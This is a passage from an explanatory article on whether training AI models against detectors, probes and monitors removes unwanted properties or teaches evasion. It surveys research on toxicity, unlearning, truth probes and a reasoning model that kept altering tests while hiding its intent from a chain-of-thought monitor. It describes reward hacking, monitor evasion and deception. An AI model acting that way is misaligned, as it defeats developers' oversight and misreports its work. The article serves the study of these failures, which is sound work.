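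Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the four combinations of two features: whether the model learned from its own answers, and whether training penalised bad answers as well as rewarding good ones. Of the two features, only learning from its own answers kept the KL divergence small, which supports the explanation by sampling. The bias was not perfect, though, because the small network forgot even less when they worked out the closest correct labelling and trained it to copy those labels than when they used reinforcement learning.

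Reinforcement learning also changed activations less than supervised fine-tuning did. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the model's internal representations had a similarity of 0.94 to the original's after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. This is mildly encouraging for people who use probes, because the patterns a probe was fitted to are more likely to survive. But none of these experiments included a detector, and a high average similarity on Wikipedia doesn't rule out a change in the few directions that a probe uses.

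Other studies partly support this picture. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller KL divergences and less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between the two was only 0.52. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that uses the KL divergence on the old task's outputs, not the new task's. By the same reasoning, a shop assistant that has barely changed on its training questions may have changed more on others.

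*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reinforcement learning finds answers outside the model's existing repertoire, by sampling answers before and after training on tasks with checkable solutions. More questions lost a correct answer that the model had produced before training than gained a new one. Training can therefore produce new answers, but its main effect was to make some existing answers more reliable at the expense of others. If neither honesty nor any form of evasion is common at the start, these results give little basis for predicting which will emerge first.

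The sampling argument also doesn't apply when gradient descent runs through the probe. That training can change the activations behind an answer without changing its words, so a model that evades the probe may have almost no KL divergence from the starting model, because KL divergence compares only outputs. When the probe's score is only part of the reward, training lowers that score mainly by making different answers more common, and any change in the activations behind the same answer is a side effect.

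### Less toxic text from a nearly unchanged model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined how much changed inside a language model when training made it less toxic. They studied GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million parameters, and trained it with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO gives a model pairs of texts and raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other, with a built-in penalty for moving away from a reference model. In each pair, the preferred text was a harmless continuation of a sentence from Wikipedia and the other was a toxic continuation.

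On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme responses, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model's general ability declined slightly, with its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rising from 21.7 to 23.34.

Training barely changed the model's weights. Before the training, Lee and colleagues had identified neurons that promote insults and obscenities when active, and these neurons kept almost the same weights afterwards. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 would mean that the two point in exactly the same direction. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had combined to shift the model's internal state away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues describe the toxic ability as bypassed, not removed, and they confirmed this by bringing the toxicity score back up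 to 0.458. They suspect that the changes were so small and widely spread because training penalised moving away from the reference model.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later disputed part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to its levels after training and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of training's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. If quieter toxic neurons were the main cause of the reduction, it should have reproduced nearly all of it.

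The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same layers. Slightly more than half of these neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, so the net effect was a reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied the activity of all the neurons that had moved away, toxicity fell about as much as it had in training, or more. Their method treats toxicity as a single direction in the activations, and they acknowledge that it may involve several.

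The least-penalty formula predicts this kind of spreading. When the penalty grows with the square of the movement, getting a given fall from 100 equally useful and equally penalised directions incurs a hundredth of the penalty of getting it from one. Training is therefore more likely to alter many neurons slightly than to quiet a few. Yang and colleagues disagree with Lee and colleagues about the mechanism but reach a similar conclusion about the outcome, writing that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked".

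Training removed about half of the toxic text, at least on these prompts, and neither study suggests that the models had learned insults that the toxicity scorer misses. But the models could still produce toxic text, so the lower scores were misleading if the property in question is that ability. In either case, training stopped at a state very close to the original, as one would expect if the remaining ability was no longer penalised.

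Sometimes the detected property can't be removed. Any text a language model writes is machine-written, so a detector of machine-written text can only be evaded. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a model against one such detector cut the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63, while the model's perplexity rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. AUROC here is the chance that the detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one.

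## What makes a property expensive to give up?

A language model can't stop its text being machine-written, but it can lose most other unwanted properties, some much more easily than others. A property is hard to remove if it earns reward or depends on parts of the model that also do useful work, and easy to remove otherwise. If the shop assistant opened every reply with a compliment that customers ignored, dropping the compliment would lose no reward and would probably take only a small change.

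### Properties that earn reward

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is why models still produce plausible falsehoods after training meant to reduce them. Developers who train for high test scores also train for made-up answers. To discourage those answers, a penalty from a detector would have to outweigh the reward for guessing.

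The shop assistant's false answers earn reward in the same way, through customers' ratings, as undetected lies did in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

### Properties that share machinery with useful abilities

Removing a property can also damage abilities that developers want to keep. Developers call this loss the *alignment tax*. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

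Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether shared machinery causes this kind of damage. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. For a share of the training steps, ranging from none in one model to all in another, they let biology articles change only a small set of parameters. This restriction made the models' representations of biology more distinct from those of other subjects. They then tried to remove the models' knowledge of biology.

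The researchers then applied three standard removal methods to every model and compared models that had lost the same amount of biology knowledge. Under two of the methods, the models whose biology knowledge was most distinct lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model. Under the third, the ordinary model lost only 1.3 times as much as they did, and the standard errors overlapped. The damage also depended heavily on the method, with one doing about a hundredth as much as another.

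Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than the overlap between subjects. A body of facts may also be easier to separate than a habit like lying, which can use abilities the shop needs, such as working out what a customer wants to hear.

Removal doesn't always do such damage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, concludes that the evidence supports measuring the loss in each case instead of assuming that it is unavoidable. After training against a detector, however, a small alignment tax could mean either that removing the property did little damage or that the model kept the property and evaded the detector.

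### Paying for work that nobody can measure

Economists have studied a similar choice in *principal–agent* models, in which an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) but cannot directly observe the worker's effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider agents with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. Some might cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

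In their model, teaching basic skills is task 1, which the school can measure, and teaching higher-level thinking is task 2, which it can't. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best reward per unit of task 1 is

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more of each task. C is the teacher's private cost of effort, and the ratio of its second derivatives, C₁₂/C₂₂, is how much of task 2 each extra unit of task 1 displaces. The best reward is the value of the measured work minus the value of what it displaces. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of higher-level teaching, and an hour of higher-level teaching is worth twice as much as an hour on basic skills, the school should pay nothing for test scores. If the tasks are *complements*, meaning that doing more of one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay more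 than B₁.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time. If attention to detail is essential but nobody can measure it, and time spent on detail is lost to speed, a bonus for speed leads the builder to neglect detail entirely, so a fixed wage is better. This assumes that builders do some careful work without a bonus. The closest equivalent to that unrewarded care in a language model is its habits from earlier training, which persist if nothing in the reward pushes against them.

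Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for tasks that compete with it. If the task is impossible to measure, only the second option is available. For the phone maker, this would mean giving customers' ratings less weight.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the model to AI training. They assume that an AI system divides a limited amount of effort among many aspects of quality, and that its evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the system will put less effort into the other aspects than its developers would want, or at best the same amount. They describe this as inevitable, but they don't prove how large the shortfall will be, and they accept that effort on one aspect can also improve related aspects that the evaluation leaves out. The proof is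 therefore a reason to expect some distortion, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular detector will produce mostly evasion or mostly removal.

### When studying pays better than cheating

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out exactly when a scoring rule can induce the effort its designer wants. In their example, a student's grade depends on a test and on homework. Each unit of effort spent cheating on the test adds 3 to the test score, and each unit spent copying homework adds 3 to the homework score. Each unit spent studying adds 2 to each score.

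Suppose scores rise in proportion to effort. A unit of studying adds 2 to both of a student's scores, while a unit of cheating adds 3 to the test score alone and a unit of copying adds 3 to the other score alone. Cheating and copying are each more efficient at raising a single score, but matching a unit of studying on both scores takes two thirds of a unit of each, or 4/3 units in total. The teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by weighting the scores equally, so that a unit of studying adds 2 to the grade and a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for more than two thirds of the grade, however, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. And if cheating and copying added 5 instead of 3, matching a unit of studying would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 units, and no choice of weights would make the student study.

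For the general condition, let αₖᵢ be the amount that one unit of action k adds to feature i, where a feature is anything the scoring rule can read. To find out whether a rule can induce action j, look for the mixture of actions that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of j does, with the least total effort. If yₖ is the effort that the mixture puts into action k, that total is

κⱼ = min Σₖ yₖ, subject to Σₖ αₖᵢyₖ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature i, and every yₖ ≥ 0

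κⱼ can't exceed 1, because one unit of j itself satisfies the requirement. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if κⱼ is 1, some weighted sum of the features makes it optimal to put all effort into j. If κⱼ is below 1, the agent can always do better by replacing j with the cheaper mixture. No rule can then induce j, however complicated, provided that improving the features never lowers the score and some improvement always raises it.

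In the phone shop, the features are the fall in the detector's reading and the customers' rating. If evasive answers improve both more per unit of effort than honest ones do, κ for honesty is below 1, and the maker can't get honest answers by changing the weight of the detector's penalty. The maker has to change what the detector measures or what customers reward.

### Why the designer needs causal knowledge

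To apply this condition, the designer has to know which actions produce real improvement. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) show in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that this requires knowledge of cause and effect. They define *improvement* as the average change in the quality the designer cares about after people respond to the rule, and they call the response *gaming* if that change is not positive.

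One of their examples is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the policy will improve the applicants. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, the policy will increase contributions without making anyone a better engineer. Records of past applicants generally can't show which explanation is right, because contributing and skill would be correlated either way.

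Miller and colleagues prove that any method that could always find an improving rule, when one exists, could also be used to find the direction of causation. Suppose two features have a direct causal link, and changing anything except the first is prohibitively expensive. If the method finds a rule that improves the second feature, the first must be a cause of the second. If it finds no such rule, the second causes the first. The proof assumes that there is always some change to a cause that improves its effect.

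They add that the result doesn't make good incentives impossible to design, because experiments can reveal causes that records can't. AI developers have an advantage over teachers and employers because they can change a model's activations directly and see whether its answers change, as Yang and colleagues did with toxic neurons.

Even a detector that measures only a side effect of the property can lead the optimiser to remove the property, for some choices of M. Miller and colleagues give an example whose solution has the same form as the least-cost change, −λM⁻¹w. Suppose a probe measures only the shop assistant's breezy tone, the penalty is λ = 1, and the diagonal entries of M are 2 for falseness and 1 for tone.

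| Off-diagonal entries of M | Change in tone | Change in falseness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (each costs the same whether or not the other changes) | −1 | 0 |
| −1 (cheaper to lower both together) | −2 | −1 |
| +1 (dearer to lower both together) | −2 | +1 |

A property that shares part of the model with another can therefore be easier to remove, as well as harder. If the same part produces both the tone and the false answers, suppressing the tone may also reduce the false answers. In the last row, training against the probe makes the answers more false.

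### Two levers

Suppose the detector's score has to fall by 6, effort is the distance moved, and β is 1. Each unit of effort lowers the score by 3 through evasion but by only 1 through removal. Evasion therefore takes 2 units of effort, for a total loss of 2. Removal takes 6 units and also forfeits 2 of reward, for a total loss of 8. The designer can change the outcome by increasing the loss from evasion or reducing the loss from removal.

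| Situation | Cost of evasion | Cost of removal | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 8 | Evasion |
| Evasion buys only 0.5 per unit | 12 | 8 | Removal |
| Evasion buys 0.9 per unit | 6.7 | 8 | Evasion |
| The property no longer earns reward | 2 | 6 | Evasion |
| Evasion buys 0.9 per unit and the property no longer earns reward | 6.7 | 6 | Removal |

In the last row, two changes that would each fail on their own are enough together.

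To make evasion harder, the designer has to build a detector that makes every easy form of it harder. If a new detector raises the effort needed for nine forms of evasion to 12 but leaves a tenth at 2, the optimiser can still evade it with an effort of 2. The designer also needs to know what forms evasion could take. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, adding a newly discovered action to the list can lower κ but never raise it. A κ of 1 therefore shows only that the listed forms of evasion give the optimiser no advantage.

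To make a property easier to give up, a designer needs to know why it improves the score and be able to change the task. The phone maker could collect ratings after customers have owned their phones for six months, when some of those who received a false yes will have ruined a phone in a swimming pool. The ratings would arrive later and there would probably be fewer of them. For hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how existing tests score uncertain answers. If a wrong answer lost a point, for example, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 50% likely to be right. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination is not enough while the main tests still reward guessing. But the whole field shares those main tests, so one developer can't fix them alone.

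Eliminating the property's reward may still not be enough, because removing the property also takes effort. With the starting values, the reward for honesty would have to exceed the reward for lying by more than 4 before removal became a better option than evasion. If the maker could arrange that, the reward would already discourage lying, and the detector would matter much less.

A developer can also make a property easier to remove by keeping it separate from useful abilities, as Wybitul and colleagues did with biology. But they did this during the original training and needed labels for the biology articles. A developer using this method would have to know in advance which property might cause trouble and be able to recognise it in the training data.

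### Agents who know their options

The economic models assume that agents know their options and choose well among them. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, students find the best way to divide their effort. Miller and colleagues require only that the agent's result comes within a fixed fraction of the best possible one. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to agents who don't fully understand the rule or the causes behind it, but these agents still choose by comparing options. By contrast, gradient descent uses only the slope at the model's current position, and reinforcement learning uses only the answers the model happens to produce.

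Wang and Huang reply that an AI system doesn't have to compare options, as long as it behaves as if it did. They suggest testing this by checking whether its choices are consistent when its budget and the prices of its options change, but they leave experiments to future work.

A process that keeps moving uphill sometimes reaches the same score as an agent who compares every option. This happens when each action has constant or diminishing returns, as Kleinberg and Raghavan assume, and the score is a weighted sum of the features.

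The difference matters when an action helps only once it is nearly complete. Suppose that evasion still takes 2 units of effort in total, but the first unit doesn't lower the detector's score at all, while removal lowers it steadily from the start. An agent who knew both options would choose evasion. With a large enough penalty, gradient descent would begin with removal, although it takes four times as much effort, because the first steps toward evasion wouldn't reduce the penalty. The reverse can also happen, as when the shop assistant settles on a hedged yes, even though a plain no would score higher, because every path to the plain no first lowers its score.

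## If the detector falls silent, how can one tell whether the property is gone?

Suppose the phone maker finishes training and the lie detector no longer flags any of the shop assistant's answers. This result fits equally well whether the assistant has stopped lying or has learned to lie undetected. The detector used in training is informative only if it still flags more answers than its usual false alarms would explain, because then the training hasn't worked.

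To learn more, the maker needs a test that an evading model would probably fail. The easiest to arrange is a *held-out detector*, which looks for the same property but wasn't used in training. Suppose the maker thinks the model is equally likely to be honest or evading, and the held-out detector would flag 80% of evading models and 10% of honest ones. If it doesn't flag the model, the odds that the model is honest rise to 4.5 to 1 (0.9 / 0.2). But if both detectors rely on similar cues, a model that evades one will often evade the other. If the held-out detector would flag only 30% of evading models, the odds rise to just 1.3 to 1.

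He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning then lowered this to 1.02%, according to GPT-4o-mini, which had also supplied the reward. Three other language models judged between 0.12% and 0.50% of the answers harmful. The reduction was therefore not limited to the judge used in training, although all four judges read the same text and could miss the same harmful answers.

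### A fresh classifier finds what the adversary missed

A *retrained detector* is harder to evade because researchers fit it after training has changed the system. It can use any remaining trace of the property, including those the original detector ignored. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, and Wehner and Fritz later used retrained probes on language models.

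Elazar and Goldberg wanted text classifiers that ignored an author's race, gender and age. An *encoder*, a small neural network, turned each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier used this list for one of two tasks: predicting whether the tweet's emojis were positive or negative, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The researchers had deleted the emojis and user names beforehand. A second classifier, the *adversary*, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same list. The adversary was trained to reduce its own error, L_adv, while the encoder was trained to reduce

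L_task − λL_adv

where L_task is the error on the main task. The adversary is the detector here, and the property is the demographic information in the encoder's output. Unlike a fixed probe, this detector kept learning as the encoder changed.

Each dataset had about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, split equally between the two groups, so guessing would score 50%. The race labels were estimates based on the words in the tweets and the users' locations. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, as if the encoder had removed the information. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and used its output for the same data to train a new classifier with the same design as the adversary.

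| Task and attribute | New classifier, ordinary encoder | New classifier, encoder trained against adversary | Main-task accuracy without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Training had removed some of the information, especially about race, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. In the first row, the adversary scored 49.0%, while the new classifier recovered race from the same encoder 56.0% of the time. On 166,000 tweets that neither the encoder nor the adversary had seen, the new classifier scored 59.7%.

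Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it more neurons, raising λ, or using several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the recovery of race on the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, and of gender from 58.5% to 54.1%. For age, the best result was 53.2%, with λ at 5, but that setting lowered accuracy on the mention task by 3.5 points and left the sentiment classifier no better than chance. Enlarging the adversary from 300 hidden neurons to 5,000 raised the recovery of age to 60.2%, slightly more than with no adversary. With ten adversaries, the encoder couldn't learn its main task. No method worked best in every case, and none removed the information completely.

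*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) gives one reason why an adversary can fall to chance while the information survives. In its example, an encoder combines two numbers, one for a person's profession and one for gender, into a single number that predicts profession. Two combinations predict profession perfectly and hold the gender adversary to 50%. One ignores gender, while the other mixes some in and leaves a wider gap between the professions. Training selects the second because the wider gap gives a slightly better score.

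A retrained classifier can also overstate how much of the property remains. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, repeated the gender and age experiments. On new authors from the same collection of tweets, the retrained classifiers scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other tweets, blogs, reviews and social media posts, they mostly scored between 48% and 53%, though age on blogs reached 55.1%. Classifiers trained on the ordinary encoder generalised just as badly, so that encoder may never have held much general information about gender or age. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and they accept that adversarial training doesn't always remove the information. But a retrained detector that beats chance only on data like its own training data may have found a quirk of that data.

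### A truth probe that never measured truth

A retrained probe can also fail when the information is still there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which a language model's prompt contains a secret bit. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the bit, and the model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

Suppose researchers fit a truth probe using only conversations with allies, as they might if they had never caught the model lying.

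| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the bit and the required answer are always the same, so the probe may have learned to read either. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe that reads the required answer will get the truth backwards. In terms of AUROC, which scores how well a probe ranks cases, this means that for rivals

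AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals in every test conversation. The reward did not involve a probe, so the model had no incentive to evade one. Yet a truth probe fitted to conversations with allies scored only 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

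The comparison between the two probes shows that the truth was still readable, even though the low score could suggest that the model had learned to hide it. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, whereas reversing the low-scoring probe's ranking would give 0.994. The better probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

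Refitting a probe can make it look as if the model has changed internally. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B under 14 different instructions for playing the game, without changing its weights. Probes refitted to allies under each instruction had truth scores from 0.080 to 1.000 with rivals, while a single fixed probe, fitted under another instruction, scored from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one instruction, both probes were perfect with allies, but with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. Fixed probes aren't always better, though. In a version where the model had to infer the bit, their scores fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds.

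These experiments used one artificial game with one-word answers, and the probe may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu could not get any version of the model to lie reliably when it had to infer the bit. The paper also doesn't claim that aliasing explains the probe failures other researchers have reported. But it gives the phone maker a reason to fit any new probe to both true and false answers, using the specification sheets as labels, before interpreting a low score.

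### Information the model may not use

If training removes the shop assistant's false answers, the maker will have none left to fit a new probe to. The maker could have the assistant read false answers that someone else wrote, and a probe might distinguish them from true ones perfectly, but this would show only that the assistant recognises false answers. An honest assistant should recognise them too, since it may have to represent that "yes" would be false before it can tell a customer "no".

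Jayabahu tested whether a model uses the information it has by pushing its activations in the direction that the better probe read as the truth. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, this made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful when the bit was 1. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a stronger push made 57% of answers truthful. Even that doesn't prove that the model uses the truth, because the push may favour one answer whatever the bit is.

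The probe may not be detecting the concept at all. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can rely partly on correlated features even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. This happens if the correlated features help separate the examples closest to the boundary, because standard training favours a wider gap there. A new lie probe could therefore succeed partly by responding to the assistant's breezy tone.

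### Checking the answers themselves

The maker can avoid these problems by comparing the assistant's answers with the specification sheets. If 300 randomly chosen answers are all true, the maker can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers to such questions are false. The maker can check a sample even when checking every answer would be impractical.

He and colleagues measured behaviour in this way with a second model, which they had trained to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Some prompts contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed it. The researchers counted how often the hint made the model switch to the wrong answer on questions it answered correctly without a hint. It switched 70.3% of the time at first, and 5.9% after further training on correctly reasoned answers. Since the right answers were known, the model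 couldn't lower this figure by fooling a judge.

When a test finds no trace of a property, that result applies only to the kinds of question the researchers asked. *K-Bench* (2026), a test suite for methods that make models forget information, notes that for many of these methods, a model's answers to a held-out set of questions are treated as sufficient evidence of what it still knows. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite earlier work in which changing the format of the questions brought back supposedly forgotten information.

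### Trying to bring the property back

A more demanding test is to train the model a little further and see whether the property returns. Researchers have used it mainly to study *machine unlearning*, training meant to make a model forget particular knowledge, such as how to build biological weapons. The simplest version retrains the model on the forgotten material and counts the training steps until the knowledge returns. But the model may be learning the material from scratch, and there is no reliable baseline for how long that should take.

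Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining on some facts and testing others. They define removal strictly: if the answer to a question had been different, the model's weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. They chose facts that are nearly impossible to infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and trained Llama 3 8B to forget all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. If the model can answer questions about the 157 much better than by guessing, it must have kept that knowledge in its weights. The measure is

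recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Researchers tested three unlearning methods. One increased the model's error on the unwanted facts, one (RMU) disrupted the activations those facts produced, and one trained the model on wrong answers. The methods hid most of the knowledge rather than removing it. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

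The results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model in a later round of training. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. After the same retraining, a model that had never seen the birthdays answered 31.2% of the four-option questions correctly. If the original model scored close to 100%, even complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 31%, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short extra round of training is easier to remove, and warn that tests using such knowledge may make unlearning look more effective than it is.

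They also checked that their test could find knowledge they had hidden on purpose. They stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and then trained only the second half to suppress them. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays restored it to 83%. A probe can miss such knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes score poorly on models treated with RMU, even though suitable prompts can still extract the facts.

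Failing to recover the facts doesn't prove that they were removed. If a model hid each fact by a separate mechanism, retraining it on some facts might not reveal the others. The method also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it can't easily test for a general skill such as programming, or a habit such as lying.

Later work has mostly found the same weakness. *SoK* (2025), a survey, concludes that unlearning methods based on increasing the model's error suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. *BLUR* (2025) reports that retraining on every kind of harmless text it tested brought back some knowledge, and more when the text was closer to the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that the right comparison is with a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison and found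 that common methods lost their effect quickly when the model was retrained on the forgotten data. A new method resisted better, but not as well as a model trained without the data.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) presents a more durable method. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of five forgotten topics, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method becomes less effective after a single pass through the forgotten material, but that material contains the answers, so the model may just have relearned them.

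He and colleagues applied the test to behaviour by taking a model they had trained to stop cheating and retraining it on examples of cheating. The share of answers that switched to the hinted option rose only from 5.9% to 7.5% after 500 examples, but reached 35.5% after 2,000. They also developed a more durable method, which trains the model to recover from partway through its own earlier cheating. With that method, the share rose from 2.0% to 21.8%.

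The reformed models' return to cheating looks like a hidden habit resurfacing, but the original model provides a rough control. It already followed the hints 26.1% of the time before the researchers taught it to cheat, and 2,000 training examples raised this to 70.3%. If the two rounds of training were comparable, the reformed models picked up cheating more slowly than the original had. Retraining the reformed models on 6,000 reasoning examples also raised the rate, from 5.9% to 11.1%, or from 2.0% to 4.1% with the more durable method. This increase is harder to explain as fresh teaching, because those examples had nothing to do with the hints.

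If the phone maker had saved a copy of the assistant from before customers' ratings taught it to lie, it could run a similar test with that copy as a control. It would train both models on the same few false answers about batteries, then ask both about swimming pools. If the reformed assistant began giving false answers much sooner than the saved copy, some of the old habit probably survived.

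## What happened when a reasoning model was trained against a monitor of its reasoning?

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns when its reward depends on a monitor of its chain of thought. They used programming tasks, where they could check for cheating by running the original tests on the model's code. The model cheated less than one trained without the monitor, but the monitor missed nearly all of the cheating that remained.

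### A monitor that worked

The experiment grew out of OpenAI's training of what was then its most advanced reasoning model. During training, researchers had a weaker model, GPT-4o, read transcripts of the model's programming work and look for reward hacking. The stronger model found two ways to pass tests without doing the work, and both spread to nearly all of its programming tasks before the researchers closed the loopholes. The researchers could later find both hacks with a simple text search, so they could count how many instances GPT-4o had missed. GPT-4o caught 95% of instances when it read the whole transcript, including the reasoning, and 60% when it read only the model's actions and final outputs.

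The reasoning helped the monitor because the model often wrote down its plan to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may happen because language models learn from human text, so the reasoning that helps them most is likely to be in ordinary language. They also suggest that each passage affects what comes next. Once a model has written that a task looks hard and that it might skip some tests, it is more likely to skip them than to write a proper solution.

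If cheating usually follows a written plan to cheat, penalising the plan might prevent the cheating. Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced reasoning model.

### Less cheating, and almost none of it caught

Each task gave the model a small program that failed some of its tests, and the model earned its reward by making every test pass. The researchers deliberately made it possible for the model to alter the tests, although its instructions told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as the model had left them but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes. This definition doesn't depend on the monitor, so it can serve as the detected property. It misses other kinds of cheating, but when the researchers read solutions, they found that altering the tests was the kind the model learned most easily.

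The researchers trained two versions of the model. The baseline version earned its reward just by passing the tests. The penalised version also had to avoid triggering the monitor. The monitor was again GPT-4o, but it now read only the chain of thought.

The baseline version cheated more and more as training went on, because altering a test was easier than fixing the program. By about halfway through training, the monitor, GPT-4o, had a true positive rate close to 100%. GPT-4o had not changed, but the model's reasoning had become more explicit about its plans to cheat.

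The penalised version produced more genuine solutions than the baseline throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's true positive rate fell almost to zero. Training had therefore removed some of the cheating and taught the model to evade the monitor on most of the rest. A developer relying only on the monitor would have seen little or no sign of cheating.

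In one example from late in training, the model considers several plausible fixes in its reasoning and lists files to check, then alters a test so that it passes trivially. This doesn't require a secret plan, because altering a test is simple enough that the model may not need to reason about it in writing. Baker and colleagues report that the penalised model carried out hacks it had not explicitly reasoned about. To evade the monitor, it only had to leave out a statement of intent that did little to help it cheat.

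Like the shop assistant's breezy tone, that statement is correlated with the property and is easy for the model to drop. Although the monitor read only the reasoning, cheating probably fell as well because the two are connected. If writing down a plan to cheat makes cheating more likely, a model that writes such plans less often should also cheat somewhat less.

More complicated cheating may be harder to hide, because a model may need to work through the steps in writing. Baker and colleagues think this protection could weaken as models improve. They also point out that enough reinforcement learning might lead a model to reason in a language of its own that no monitor can read.

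### When the penalty stopped helping

Developers can also use a monitor without training against it. In *rejection sampling*, the model writes a solution, the monitor checks it, and the model tries again if the monitor flags it. Baker and colleagues simulated this at different stages of training, allowing up to 32 attempts per task.

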